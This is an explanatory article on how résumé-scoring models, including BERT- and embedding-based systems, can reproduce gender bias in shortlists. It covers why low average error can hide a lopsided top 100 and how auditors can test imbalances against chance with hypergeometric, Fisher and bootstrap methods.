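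Software that writes résumés can add its own gender cues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) used several language models to write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles. They combined each profile with 40 names, so the apparent gender changed while the qualifications stayed the same. After they removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, a simple word-based detector scored 90% on the same kind of pairwise test for résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 91.5% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

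The strongest cue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German term for a specialist, which both models used more often when the name was a woman's. Leininger and colleagues caution that being able to recover gender is not direct evidence of discrimination in hiring.

Removing explicit gender terms from FairCVdb also left gender cues behind. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could still predict gender correctly for roughly 75–80% of the profiles using nine text-embedding models.

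### What the bias does to the best candidates

In their 2025 experiment, Peña and colleagues tested their biography-based scoring model with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The inputs did not include gender. They took the top 500 of the 4,800 test profiles and calculated recall against the 500 highest unbiased scores.

When the models were trained on unbiased scores, men made up 48.6% of the BERT model's list and 47.8% of the RoBERTa model's. Training on biased scores raised these shares to 69.4% and 67.0%. Both are below the 77% of men in the 2020 face experiment, but this is not evidence that newer models are fairer, because the inputs and list lengths differ. A longer list leaves less room for imbalance, since a list of everyone in the pool would be half women however biased the scores were.

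Training the BERT model on biased scores lowered women's recall from 79.6% to 54.8% and raised men's from 76.8% to 87.6%, so women lost places in the top 100. Overall recall fell from 78.2% to 71.2%, so the employer also lost good candidates.

The reported percentages fit a true top 500 of 250 women and 250 men, so we can work out the number of people in each group. The biased BERT list had 153 women, of whom 137 (90%) were in the true top 500, and 347 men, of whom 219 (63%) were. It left out 113 women and 31 men who belonged in the top 500, and 128 of the 144 people who took their places were men.

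The model trained on biased scores put 104 more men on the list than the unbiased model did, but only 27 of the additional places went to men in the true top 500. Men's higher recall therefore does not mean the model became better at assessing men. An employer who checked only whether the best men were getting through would think the model had improved.

### Two remedies, by share and by recall

Peña and colleagues tested two ways to stop the models from learning the bias. Both kept the biased training scores.

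One remedy removes words that reveal gender from the biographies. The integrated gradients technique estimates how much each word contributed to a score. It starts from a blank input, moves step by step towards the real one, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each word along the way. The researchers collected the 20 most influential words or word fragments from each résumé, then compared the most frequent ones by gender and professional sector.

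Some of these words were plainly gendered, such as "husband", while others reflected stereotypes. In the education sector, "children", "psychology" and "health" were among the influential words for women, and "technology", "engineering" and "economics" were among those for men. The researchers masked names and the words they judged to reveal gender, then retrained the model. This method requires judgement, because a word like "engineering" may indicate both gender and relevant knowledge.

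The other remedy changes the training instead of the text. An extra classifier learns to predict gender from the 300 numbers that the scoring network calculates from each biography. The network learns to predict the scores while making gender harder for the classifier to predict. This is called adversarial training because the two parts have opposing objectives.

The table gives the results for BERT.

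| Training | Women's share of top 500 | Women's recall | Men's recall | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 79.6% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores, no remedy | 30.6% | 54.8% | 87.6% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, revealing words removed | 49.2% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 83.0% |

Removing words brings the list closer to an even gender split than adversarial training does and leaves a smaller recall gap (2 points compared with 6.8), so it is the better remedy on statistical parity and equality of opportunity. However, adversarial training finds more of the best candidates of both genders, with eight more women and 30 more men, although its list has 17 fewer women in total.

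The RoBERTa results follow the same pattern. Women made up 51.0% of the list with word removal and 45.4% with adversarial training, but word removal had lower recall for both women (74.4% versus 76.6%) and men (71.6% versus 83.4%). All four lists pass the four-fifths rule, so checking that rule alone would not reveal these differences between the remedies.

An employer who wants to find the strongest candidates has good reason to prefer adversarial training. Someone who thinks qualified women and men should have equal chances could still object, because most of the improvement goes to men. Making men's results worse would close the gap without helping any woman, so an auditor should report recall for each gender as well as the difference.

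Surprisingly, the model with adversarial training also had higher recall than the model that learned from unbiased scores. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing gender information made the model concentrate on other features. That could explain why it did better than the biased model, but it explains less convincingly why it did better than a model that had no gender bias to learn. The extra training task may have helped for some unrelated reason. Adding the same task to a model that learns from unbiased scores would help show whether this is true.

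Adversarial training did not remove every trace of gender from the network. In plots of the network's internal data, the biased model's profiles separated mainly by gender. After adversarial training, they grouped by professional sector again, but women and men were still distinguishable within each sector. This is consistent with the remaining shortfall of women on the list.

### How far the results apply to real hiring

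FairCVtest shows that a model can learn a bias from its training scores and reproduce it without being given anyone's gender. It cannot show how large the effect is at any particular employer, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty, and a smaller one would produce a less lopsided list. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive version in which users set the amount of bias.

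The penalty is also unusually easy to learn if the gap is the same for everyone, as Ortega and colleagues describe it. Human assessors are unlikely to be so consistent. They may penalise women for some jobs but not others, or react to a career break rather than to gender itself. A model would then have to learn a more complicated pattern, possibly from far fewer than 19,200 examples.

A more serious limitation is that candidates' abilities do not depend on gender, which Ortega and colleagues call an "ideal scenario." This is why a model that saw only merits produced a perfectly even list in 2020. If women in a real pool had fewer years of experience on average, experience would be a clue to gender, and a model could use it to reproduce part of the penalty. Removing experience from the résumé would hide the clue but also discard information relevant to the job.

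In *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, the researchers removed ethnic information from the face features, but some of it could still be inferred from the merits. After the removal, the three ethnic groups made up 36.7%, 32.7% and 30.6% of the top 1,000, which was much more even than the 50.8%, 30.4% and 18.8% without it, but less even than the result for gender.

The 2025 experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, which are several years old, and kept them fixed while training only the scoring network on top. Some current systems use a general-purpose language model to score résumés directly. Such a system may have learned biases from other sources, but it does not learn from an employer's past scores, so FairCVtest provides little evidence about it.

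Better tests need more realistic data, which is hard to obtain because résumés contain so much personal information. For *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) collected 1,211 real CVs from volunteers, who also reported characteristics such as gender, age and disability. They used these to model 1,730 synthetic CVs, whose work histories should be more realistic than the independently generated merits in FairCVdb. Most of the original CVs were in Spanish, and office and technology workers were over-represented. The synthetic CVs also leave out names, photographs and biographies, so they cannot be used to test whether a model infers gender from a face or a piece of writing.

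## How can a model with low average error produce a lopsided shortlist?

Developers usually judge a scoring model by how close its scores come to the target scores, which are the scores it learns to predict. A common measure is the mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |predicted score − target score|

Mean absolute error (MAE) is an average over all N résumés. In a pool of 4,800, the 100 people on the shortlist account for about 2% of that average's terms, so a model can misjudge them and still have a low MAE. MAE also doesn't show whether each score was too high or too low, and it counts any departure from the target scores as error, even if biased assessors gave those scores.

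Researchers working on software that recommends products or films faced a similar problem. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), they relied on mean absolute error (MAE) and a closely related measure for almost two decades before they came to see recommendation as a ranking task.

### A small shift has a large effect at the top

Suppose a pool contains 2,400 women and 2,400 men who are equally good. The model's scores for each gender follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of them lie within 0.1 of the average. That spread includes a random error in each score, relative to its target, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Now suppose the model lowers every woman's score by 0.01 and raises every man's by 0.01.

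Before the shift, the errors average zero, and their average size is the standard deviation times √(2/π):

MAE = 0.05 × 0.798 = 0.0399

After the shift, the errors centre on −0.01 for women and +0.01 for men. For a normal error with mean m and standard deviation s, the average size is:

s × √(2/π) × exp(−m²/2s²) + |m| × [1 − 2Φ(−|m|/s)]

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With these numbers the two terms are 0.0391 and 0.0016, so MAE is 0.0407, a 2% increase. The increase is small because the shift brings many scores closer to their targets. For example, a woman's score that was 0.03 too high is now 0.02 too high. The error shrinks for 46% of people and grows for 54%, and most of the changes cancel out.

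The shortlist changes much more. Without the shift, the cutoff for the top 100 is 2.04 standard deviations above the average. About 2.08% of each gender score higher than that, which gives 50 women and 50 men. With the shift, women's average is 0.1 standard deviations below the middle of the pool and men's is 0.1 above it. The new cutoff c, in standard deviations from the middle, solves this equation:

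2,400 × [1 − Φ(c + 0.1)] + 2,400 × [1 − Φ(c − 0.1)] = 100

The cutoff is about 2.05. A woman must therefore score 2.15 standard deviations above the women's average to make the list, and 1.59% of women do. A man must score only 1.95 standard deviations above the men's average, and 2.58% of men do. The list has 38 women and 62 men.

The effect is strongest at the top because a bell curve falls away faster further from its centre. Women and men are equally common at the middle score of the pool. There are 82 women for every 100 men at 0.1 above the middle, 67 at 0.2 above and 55 at 0.3 above. Shorter lists draw on the higher scores, so they are more lopsided. The table gives expected numbers, and any single pool will vary from them by chance.

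| Length of list | Women | Men | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 31.5 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 38 | 62 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 207 | 293 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 431 | 569 | 0.76 |
| 2,400 | 1,104 | 1,296 | 0.85 |

The same model passes the four-fifths rule if the employer keeps half of the pool but fails it if the employer keeps 1,000 people or fewer. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes a similar pattern in a model of lending. The gap between two groups in how many creditworthy applicants get a loan is much larger when the lender picks only the best applicants than when it rejects only the worst.

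As the shift gets smaller, the increase in MAE shrinks faster than the imbalance in the shortlist because, for small shifts, the increase in MAE depends on the square of the shift, while the imbalance is roughly proportional to the shift itself. A shift of 0.005 in each direction raises MAE by only 0.5% but still leaves 44 women and 56 men in the top 100.

Small average shifts occur in practice. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five language models' mean salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for male versions of the same résumés. The effect at the top can also favour women, since *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that candidates with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average.

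How much a small shift in scores changes a shortlist depends on how widely scores vary among the people competing for the same places. *Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems* (Shkajoti, 2026) used 384 synthetic CVs to test a model that scores CVs by their similarity to a job description. Men's CVs scored 0.00475 higher on average than matching women's CVs, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the CVs were ranked in sets of eight that differed only in gender and nationality, men took all 48 first places and 100 of the 144 places in the top three. When all 384 CVs competed together, the top 10% had 20 men and 18 women. The CVs in this larger pool also differed in seniority and writing style, so the same small gap decided far fewer places.

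### A wider spread of scores can have the same effect

A shortlist can be lopsided even when women and men have the same average score. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 for women's scores and 0.11 for men's. The cutoff for the top 100 is then 0.214 above the shared average, which is 2.14 standard deviations for women and 1.95 for men. About 1.60% of women and 2.56% of men score above it, so the list again has 38 women and 62 men.

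Here the imbalance changes faster with the length of the list. The top 10 has about three women and seven men, while the top 1,000 has 473 women and 527 men. A list of half the pool is evenly split, and a longer one has slightly more women than men. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves this generally for normally distributed scores with equal averages. The group with the wider spread has the higher selection rate if the employer selects less than half of the pool, and the lower rate if it selects more than half.

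An auditor could detect the earlier shift by averaging the signed error (predicted minus target) for each gender, which would give −0.01 for women and +0.01 for men. With the wider spread, the average is zero for both, because men's scores are too high about as often as they are too low.

Whether MAE reveals the wider spread in men's scores depends on what causes that spread. If the model exaggerates each man's distance from the average by 10%, overall MAE rises from 0.0399 to about 0.0422, assuming the model's other errors are unrelated to the target scores. If men's scores contain more random error, MAE is about 0.054 for men and 0.040 for women, which an auditor would notice by calculating MAE separately for each gender. If men's target scores really are more spread out, a model with no error would produce the same list, so the auditor would have to examine the targets instead.

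Emelianov and colleagues focus on random error. They suggest that an employer may judge one group less precisely because it has less experience with that group. The larger random error spreads that group's estimated scores more widely, so more of its members appear exceptional by luck. In this model, selecting the same proportion of each group yields people of higher average true quality than selecting the highest scorers regardless of group. The proof assumes that the groups are equally good and differ only in how precisely the employer judges them. The researchers do not claim that the result holds when the scores are also biased.

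A trained model may respond to uncertainty in the opposite way. The best estimate of a candidate's quality is not the noisy observation itself but a value closer to the average:

best estimate = average + [V / (V + E)] × (observation − average)

If true quality and the error have equal variance, the best estimate of a candidate's quality is halfway between the observation and the average. A model that minimises squared error learns to make this kind of adjustment. If it has less information about women, it will pull their scores closer to the average, and fewer women will reach the top of the ranking. Emelianov and colleagues show that an employer who uses these best estimates for a short list selects fewer people from the group it judges less precisely. A wider spread in men's scores could therefore mean that the model has either less or more information about men, depending on how it produces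 its scores.

### Low error can mean that a model has copied the bias

So far, we have assumed that the target scores are trustworthy. If they are biased, a model can lower its MAE by reproducing the bias. Suppose the assessors scored every woman 0.1 lower than she deserved and every man correctly. A model that copied the assessors' scores exactly would have a lower MAE than one that predicted exactly what each person deserved.

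| Model | MAE against the assessors' scores | MAE against the deserved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the assessors | 0 | 0.05 |
| Predicts what each person deserves | 0.05 | 0 |

The averages are 0.05 because half the pool are women and the model is wrong by 0.1 for each of them. An employer usually has only the assessors' scores, so the first model would look perfect and the second would look worse. No model that ignores gender can have an average error below 0.05 against the assessors' scores, because it must give a woman and a man with the same merits the same score, while the assessors score them differently.

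FairCVtest showed in 2020 that a model with lower error can produce a more lopsided shortlist. Peña and colleagues trained three main models on biased scores. The one given gender had the lowest error and the most lopsided shortlist. The one given only merits had the highest error and an even shortlist, and the one given face features was in between on both.

This affects how to interpret the widespread finding that fairer models are less accurate. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that an ideal dataset always exists on which the fairest model is also the most accurate, even if that model appears less accurate on the biased data. They conclude that it is a mistake to measure accuracy against data that reflect bias. Their proof does not show what the unbiased scores for a real pool would be, so an employer still needs evidence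 about them. *How to be fair?* (2024) recounts experiments in which Wick and colleagues also found that fairness and accuracy rise together when both are measured on fair data.

Biased targets can also distort a comparison of errors between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect" and demonstrates it with software that outlines objects in pictures. In one test, the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75%. The gap between groups appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured with the corrupted labels, but it grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured with clean labels.

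The remedy is a second, more trustworthy set of targets. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses a dataset of 856 students that has one. The models learn from people's guesses about how the students would do at school, and their predictions are then checked against the students' actual results. These results are less biased than the guesses, though the researchers accept that some bias probably remains. Employers seldom have an equivalent second set.

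### Nine embedding models compared

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys provide the most detailed evidence on error and shortlists. They used FairCVdb and its biased scores to test nine embedding models, which turn a biography into a list of numbers. GloVe and fastText give each word a fixed set of numbers and average them across the biography. BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet take the surrounding words into account. all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are designed for whole sentences. The other two are commercial models from OpenAI, one large and one small.

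A scoring network combined these numbers with each candidate's merits and learned to predict the biased scores. The researchers ran it on the original biographies, from which a separate classifier could identify gender at least 96.9% of the time, and on copies without names, pronouns or titles. For each version, they trained the network in the ordinary way and then adversarially, to make gender harder to detect in its internal data.

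The tables give the results for the 4,800 test profiles. Each cell shows the figure for ordinary training first and adversarial training second. KL compares women's scores with men's across the whole pool, and the ratio is the selection-rate ratio for the top 100. The published recall percentages imply that 51 women and 49 men have the 100 highest unbiased scores.

**Original biographies**

| Embedding model | MAE | KL | Ratio in top 100 | Women's recall | Men's recall |
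|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.064 → 0.047 | 0.249 → 0.042 | 0.266 → 0.562 | 41% → 61% | 98% → 94% |
| GloVe | 0.029 → 0.042 | 0.248 → 0.082 | 0.235 → 0.695 | 35% → 67% | 98% → 86% |
| BERT | 0.039 → 0.034 | 0.217 → 0.131 | 0.266 → 0.351 | 39% → 49% | 92% → 94% |
| RoBERTa | 0.058 → 0.047 | 0.178 → 0.034 | 0.299 → 0.667 | 35% → 69% | 90% → 90% |
| MPNet | 0.044 → 0.036 | 0.273 → 0.100 | 0.250 → 0.587 | 37% → 65% | 92% → 90% |
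| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.077 → 0.038 | 0.235 → 0.084 | 0.299 → 0.562 | 41% → 65% | 90% → 92% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.064 → 0.044 | 0.163 → 0.055 | 0.316 → 0.613 | 39% → 55% | 92% → 86% |
| OpenAI large | 0.074 → 0.031 | 0.221 → 0.137 | 0.333 → 0.449 | 47% → 57% | 96% → 96% |
| OpenAI small | 0.062 → 0.030 | 0.261 → 0.160 | 0.282 → 0.493 | 41% → 61% | 94% → 96% |

**Scrubbed biographies**

| Embedding model | MAE | KL | Ratio in top 100 | Women's recall | Men's recall |
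|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.051 → 0.051 | 0.022 → 0.015 | 0.724 → 0.724 | 65% → 67% | 84% → 84% |
| GloVe | 0.053 → 0.052 | 0.014 → 0.017 | 0.754 → 0.818 | 61% → 71% | 82% → 88% |
| BERT | 0.050 → 0.048 | 0.023 → 0.021 | 0.724 → 0.754 | 67% → 69% | 82% → 92% |
| RoBERTa | 0.058 → 0.049 | 0.023 → 0.021 | 0.724 → 0.639 | 67% → 63% | 80% → 88% |
| MPNet | 0.054 → 0.050 | 0.012 → 0.015 | 0.695 → 0.786 | 67% → 75% | 82% → 88% |
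| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.052 → 0.050 | 0.028 → 0.021 | 0.724 → 0.754 | 67% → 69% | 80% → 92% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.051 → 0.050 | 0.021 → 0.028 | 0.667 → 0.887 | 63% → 71% | 84% → 84% |
| OpenAI large | 0.087 → 0.043 | 0.031 → 0.048 | 0.852 → 0.786 | 71% → 73% | 86% → 84% |
| OpenAI small | 0.082 → 0.047 | 0.025 → 0.028 | 0.923 → 0.667 | 69% → 67% | 78% → 92% |

With ordinary training on the original biographies, GloVe had the lowest error of the nine models, at 0.029, but also the worst ratio of women to men, at 0.235, with 19 women and 81 men in its top 100. Models with larger errors generally had more balanced lists, as expected from the biased-target argument, because a model must reproduce the penalty to fit the biased scores closely.

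Adversarial training raised GloVe's MAE by 45%, to 0.042, but produced a better shortlist. The list had 41 women instead of 19, and it included 76 of the true top 100 candidates instead of 66. The number of women from the true top 100 rose from 18 to 34, while the number of men fell from 48 to 42.

For the other eight embedding models, adversarial training on the original biographies both lowered the error and made the list more balanced. Copying the bias more closely therefore can't be the only way to reduce error. A model can also do so by judging merits better, and MAE does not distinguish between the two.

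Average error alone is a poor guide to how balanced a shortlist is, and the same error can accompany very different lists. With ordinary training, RoBERTa had an MAE of 0.058 on both the original and the scrubbed biographies, but its ratio was 0.299 on the original ones and 0.724 on the scrubbed ones. On scrubbed biographies, the small OpenAI model's error fell from 0.082 to 0.047 with adversarial training, but its ratio also fell, from 0.923 to 0.667.

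The way the researchers chose the settings limits what the tables show about adversarial training itself. They tuned each combination of embedding model, biography version and training method separately, minimising MAE plus a weight times KL for a range of weights. They discarded any result that another beat on both measures, and any whose MAE was more than 30% (for original biographies) or 10% (for scrubbed ones) above that of the model tuned for MAE alone. From the rest, they chose the result with the lowest KL.

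The selected weight on KL therefore differed from row to row. With ordinary training on the original biographies, GloVe's weight was the lowest of the nine, which may partly explain its low error. Error fell with adversarial training for eight models, but the selected weight also fell for six of them, so the tuning may account for some of the improvement. Testing both methods with the same weight would separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the tuning. Some of the smaller differences in balance between models may also be due to chance.

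Scrubbing had a more dependable effect than adversarial training. Every embedding model had a higher ratio with ordinary training on scrubbed biographies than with adversarial training on the original ones. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed biographies improved the ratio for five models, left one unchanged and made three worse. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training complements scrubbing but does not replace it. They caution that real CVs are noisier than FairCVdb profiles and that their clues to gender are less predictable.

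### KL can rank models differently from the shortlist

KL, an alternative to MAE, compares women's scores with men's directly, but it also covers the whole pool, and most of the pool is far from the cutoff. Among the models with ordinary training on scrubbed biographies, MPNet was the fairest by this measure, with a KL of 0.012, and OpenAI's large model had the highest KL, at 0.031. Yet MPNet's top 100 was split 59 to 41, while the large model's was split 54 to 46.

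The 2025 experiment by Peña and colleagues produced a similar result. When trained on biased scores, the RoBERTa model had a higher KL divergence than the BERT model (0.339 against 0.310) but a more balanced top 500 (a ratio of 0.493 against 0.441).

The two invented cases from earlier in this section show how this can happen. When two normal distributions have the same spread, the KL divergence between them is half the square of the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations. In the case with shifted scores, the gap is 0.2, so KL is 0.02. In the case where the averages are equal but men's scores are 10% more spread out, KL is only about 0.009. Both cases give a top 100 of 38 women and 62 men, but the case with the lower KL has fewer women in the top 10.

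Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's tuning procedure selects for low KL rather than for a balanced top 100. A developer whose recruiters see only 100 people could calculate the ratio in the top 100 of the validation data and use it alongside KL in the selection. The ratio is noisier because it depends on fewer people, which is a reason to keep KL.

### What average error is still good for

MAE can show that a model is not working even when its shortlist is gender-balanced. A model that scored everyone at random would, on average, shortlist 50 women and 50 men, but it would find only about two of the best 100 candidates. Its MAE against trustworthy targets would be high.

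A high MAE does not always mean a bad ranking. If the model in the first example added 0.1 to everyone's score, MAE would rise from 0.040 to about 0.101 and nobody's place would change. The error would matter if the employer used the scores themselves, for instance by inviting everyone above a fixed pass mark.

Developers can also track MAE over time. A sudden increase may mean that a new group of applicants differs from those in the training data, or that the software has started to misread a particular type of file. If developers split the errors by gender, the signed error can show that the model's scores for one gender are too high or too low, and the absolute error can show that its scores for one gender are less precise. Both checks work only if the target scores treat women and men alike.

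## How much imbalance is chance, and how can two models be compared?

A model that ignores gender will rarely shortlist exactly as many women as the benchmark predicts. From an evenly split pool, it might pick 46 women for one vacancy and 53 for the next. An auditor has to know how much the count can vary by chance before treating an imbalance as meaningful. The same problem arises when one model's list has a few more women than another's.

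### The range that chance produces

If a ranking has no connection with gender, the top k is a random draw from the pool as far as gender is concerned. Nobody can appear on the list twice, so the draw is without replacement, and the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each result:

P(w women) = C(W, w) × C(M, k − w) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The top line counts the lists with exactly w of the pool's W women and k − w of its M men, and the bottom line counts all possible lists of k people from the pool of N. The average number of women is k × W/N, and the standard deviation is:

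√[k × (W/N) × (M/N) × (N − k)/(N − 1)]

If a shortlist of k = 100 is drawn at random from 2,400 women and 2,400 men, it has 50 women on average, with a standard deviation of 4.95. The number of women is from 40 to 60 in about 97% of draws, and from 41 to 59 in just under 95%.

The four-fifths rule is stricter than this. In an evenly split pool, a list of 100 passes only with 45 to 55 women, so a gender-blind model fails about 27% of the time. Half of those failures have too few women and half have too few men. The earlier example of 25 women and 75 men from a pool with 30% women, which narrowly failed the rule, is also unremarkable. A gender-blind model would pick 25 or fewer women from that pool about 16% of the time and fail the rule in one direction or the other about 32% of the time.

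Many tests use the simpler binomial distribution, which treats each place on the list as a separate coin toss. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) explain in *hyperFA*IR* that it diverges from the hypergeometric distribution once the list takes more than about 10% of the pool. For a list of 100 from a pool of 4,800, the two are almost the same. But if the pool has only 150 people, half of them women, the hypergeometric range for the number of women in the top 100 is 44 to 56. The binomial range is still 40 to 60, so a binomial test would miss some real imbalances.

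A count outside the range shows that the ranking is related to gender, but not why. For example, the women in the pool may have been less qualified for that job. If there are reliable labels for which candidates are qualified, an auditor can account for this by applying the same formula to those candidates only.

### Choosing the length of the list

Longer lists are less affected by chance. The table shows what a gender-blind model does with the evenly split pool of 4,800.

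| Length of list | Women expected | Range that covers at least 95% of draws | Lists that fail the four-fifths rule by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 6–14 | 50% |
| 50 | 25 | 18–32 | 48% |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60 | 27% |
| 200 | 100 | 86–114 | 10% |
| 500 | 250 | 229–271 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 472–528 | under 0.01% |

A longer list also makes some real biases easier to detect. The model with shifted scores in the previous section put an average of 38 women in the top 100 and 207 in the top 500. The top 500 is closer to even, but its shortfall is much larger relative to the variation expected by chance. An audit of a single list would find a count below the chance range, and so detect the bias, about 61% of the time at k = 100 and 98% of the time at k = 500.

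Other biases are concentrated at the top of the ranking, so a long list dilutes them. For the earlier model whose scores were more spread out for men, the chance of detecting the bias is about 59% at k = 100, 67% at k = 500 and 45% at k = 1,000.

Statistical power is therefore a poor reason to lengthen the list beyond what recruiters read. If they read about 100 résumés, as they do at Jobindex, only candidates in the top 100 have a chance of being contacted. A balanced top 1,000 does little to help women if most of them rank below the top 100.

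Combining vacancies is a better way to reduce chance variation. Suppose recruiters read only the top 10, and an auditor adds up the lists for 50 vacancies with separate pools like this one. Chance would give about 250 women out of 500, with a standard deviation of 11. The model with shifted scores would give about 175, nearly seven standard deviations too few. In a single top 500, its shortfall is only about four standard deviations. The calculation assumes that different people apply for each job. If the same candidates appear in many pools, the lists are not independent and provide less evidence than the same number of lists from separate pools.

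The auditor should choose k before seeing the results. The model with shifted scores fails the four-fifths rule at k = 1,000 but passes at k = 2,400, so an auditor who chooses k afterwards can get either result. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) shows a similar problem in rankings from a résumé search engine. The vast majority of the rankings could be made to pass a test of gender balance by choosing a suitable assumption about how far users read. Yet under most of the assumptions tested, the rankings under-represented women more often than men.

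Choosing after the fact is a form of what *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) calls "D-hacking", a term from earlier work. The concern is that companies asked to report fairness improvements may find ones that exist only in the data they searched.

### Which FairCVdb lists differ from chance?

The results from Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys in the previous section cover 36 shortlists drawn from the same 4,800 test profiles. The most lopsided shortlist has 19 women and 81 men, a ratio of 0.235. Fewer than one in a billion lists chosen without regard to gender would be that far from even, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

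Most of the other differences are less clear. A ratio of 0.695 means 41 women, and chance produces a list at least that uneven about 9% of the time. A ratio of 0.923 means 48 women, and about 76% of gender-blind lists are at least that uneven. The first model looks much less fair than the second, but neither list on its own can be distinguished from a random draw.

Each of these percentages is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. With 36 lists, that threshold would produce about two false alarms on average even if every model were gender-blind.

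The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold here to 0.0014. Twelve of the 36 lists still have p-values below it. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/36, the second with 0.05 × 2/36 and so on. Every result up to the last p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant. The method is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results on average. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an audit of CV-screening models. With this correction, 16 of the FairCVdb lists are significant, all from models that read the original biographies.

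None of the 18 lists from scrubbed biographies shows a statistically significant imbalance after either correction, but all 18 have fewer than 50 women. That would be very unlikely by chance if the lists were independent. However, models that score the same people from similar information tend to make similar choices, so the 18 lists provide much less evidence than 18 independent lists would. A chance difference in merit between the male and female candidates does not explain the pattern, since the 100 highest unbiased scores belong to 51 women and 49 men. A small bias common to these models is plausible, and a larger set of test profiles could confirm it.

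### Comparing two models on the same pool

A fair comparison uses the same pool, shortlist length k and benchmark for both models. If the pools are separate, chance affects each list independently, and the difference between two gender-blind lists of 100 has a standard deviation of about seven women, roughly the gap between 41 and 48.

Different list lengths can also create an apparent improvement. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model to predict from 20,000 census records whether people were employed. They then ran the same model with 8-bit numbers, which require less computation but are less precise. The gap between women's and men's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the study's limit of 5. But the 8-bit version selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the original. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number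 as the original, the gap was 5.4 points, above the limit.

When the pool and k are the same, the two lists usually have many people in common. Those people cannot contribute to a difference between the models, so the test should use only candidates who appear on just one list. Suppose two lists of 100 share 80 people, 35 of them women. The other 20 people on the first list include 6 women, and the other 20 on the second include 13, so the lists have 41 and 48 women in total.

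| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the first list | 6 | 14 |
| Only on the second list | 13 | 7 |

If the models treat gender alike, gender should be unrelated to which list each of these 40 people is on. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random division of the 19 women and 21 men into two groups of 20 would be at least this uneven. It uses the hypergeometric distribution again, with these 40 people as the pool. The probability of six or fewer women in the first group is 0.028, and including results at least as uneven in the other direction doubles it to 0.056.

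A standard test that treats the lists as two independent samples of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.32. This makes the evidence look weaker because the test allows for random variation in the 80 shared places, where the models do not differ.

The overlap therefore matters as much as the totals. If the lists shared 90 people, and the remaining 10 included one woman on the first list and eight on the second, the totals would still be 41 and 48, but the p-value would be about 0.005. If they shared only 60, with 16 women among the other 40 on the first list and 23 on the second, it would be about 0.18. The ratios published for FairCVdb do not show how much any two lists overlap, so they are not enough to test whether the models with 41 and 48 women really differ. Publishing the ID numbers of the candidates on each list would make the test possible.

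A significant difference between two models' shortlists does not by itself show which model is fairer. Two shortlists of 100 people, one with 40 women and the other with 60, might differ significantly, yet both are ten women away from an even split.

Some measures, such as women's share of attention, have no simple formula for their chance range. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that works with any measure an auditor chooses. The simplest permutation test shuffles the gender labels among the candidates thousands of times and recalculates the measure each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. For the number of women on a list, this reproduces the hypergeometric result.

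### New pools and new training runs

Fisher's test concerns two finished models and one set of candidates. An employer who is choosing between them also wants to know what will happen with the next set. If there is only one pool, the bootstrap gives an approximate answer:

1. Draw 4,800 candidates at random from the pool of 4,800, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take the top 100 by each model's scores and record the difference in the number of women.
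3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Both models rank the same people in each round, so luck that affects them equally cancels out. Ul Haq and colleagues use 2,000 such rounds. Zhang and Chu use 1,000 to compare the 8-bit model with the original, with both selecting the same number of people. They find that the change in the gap could be anywhere from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 0.4, so the difference between 5.7 and 5.4 points is no evidence that the 8-bit version is fairer.

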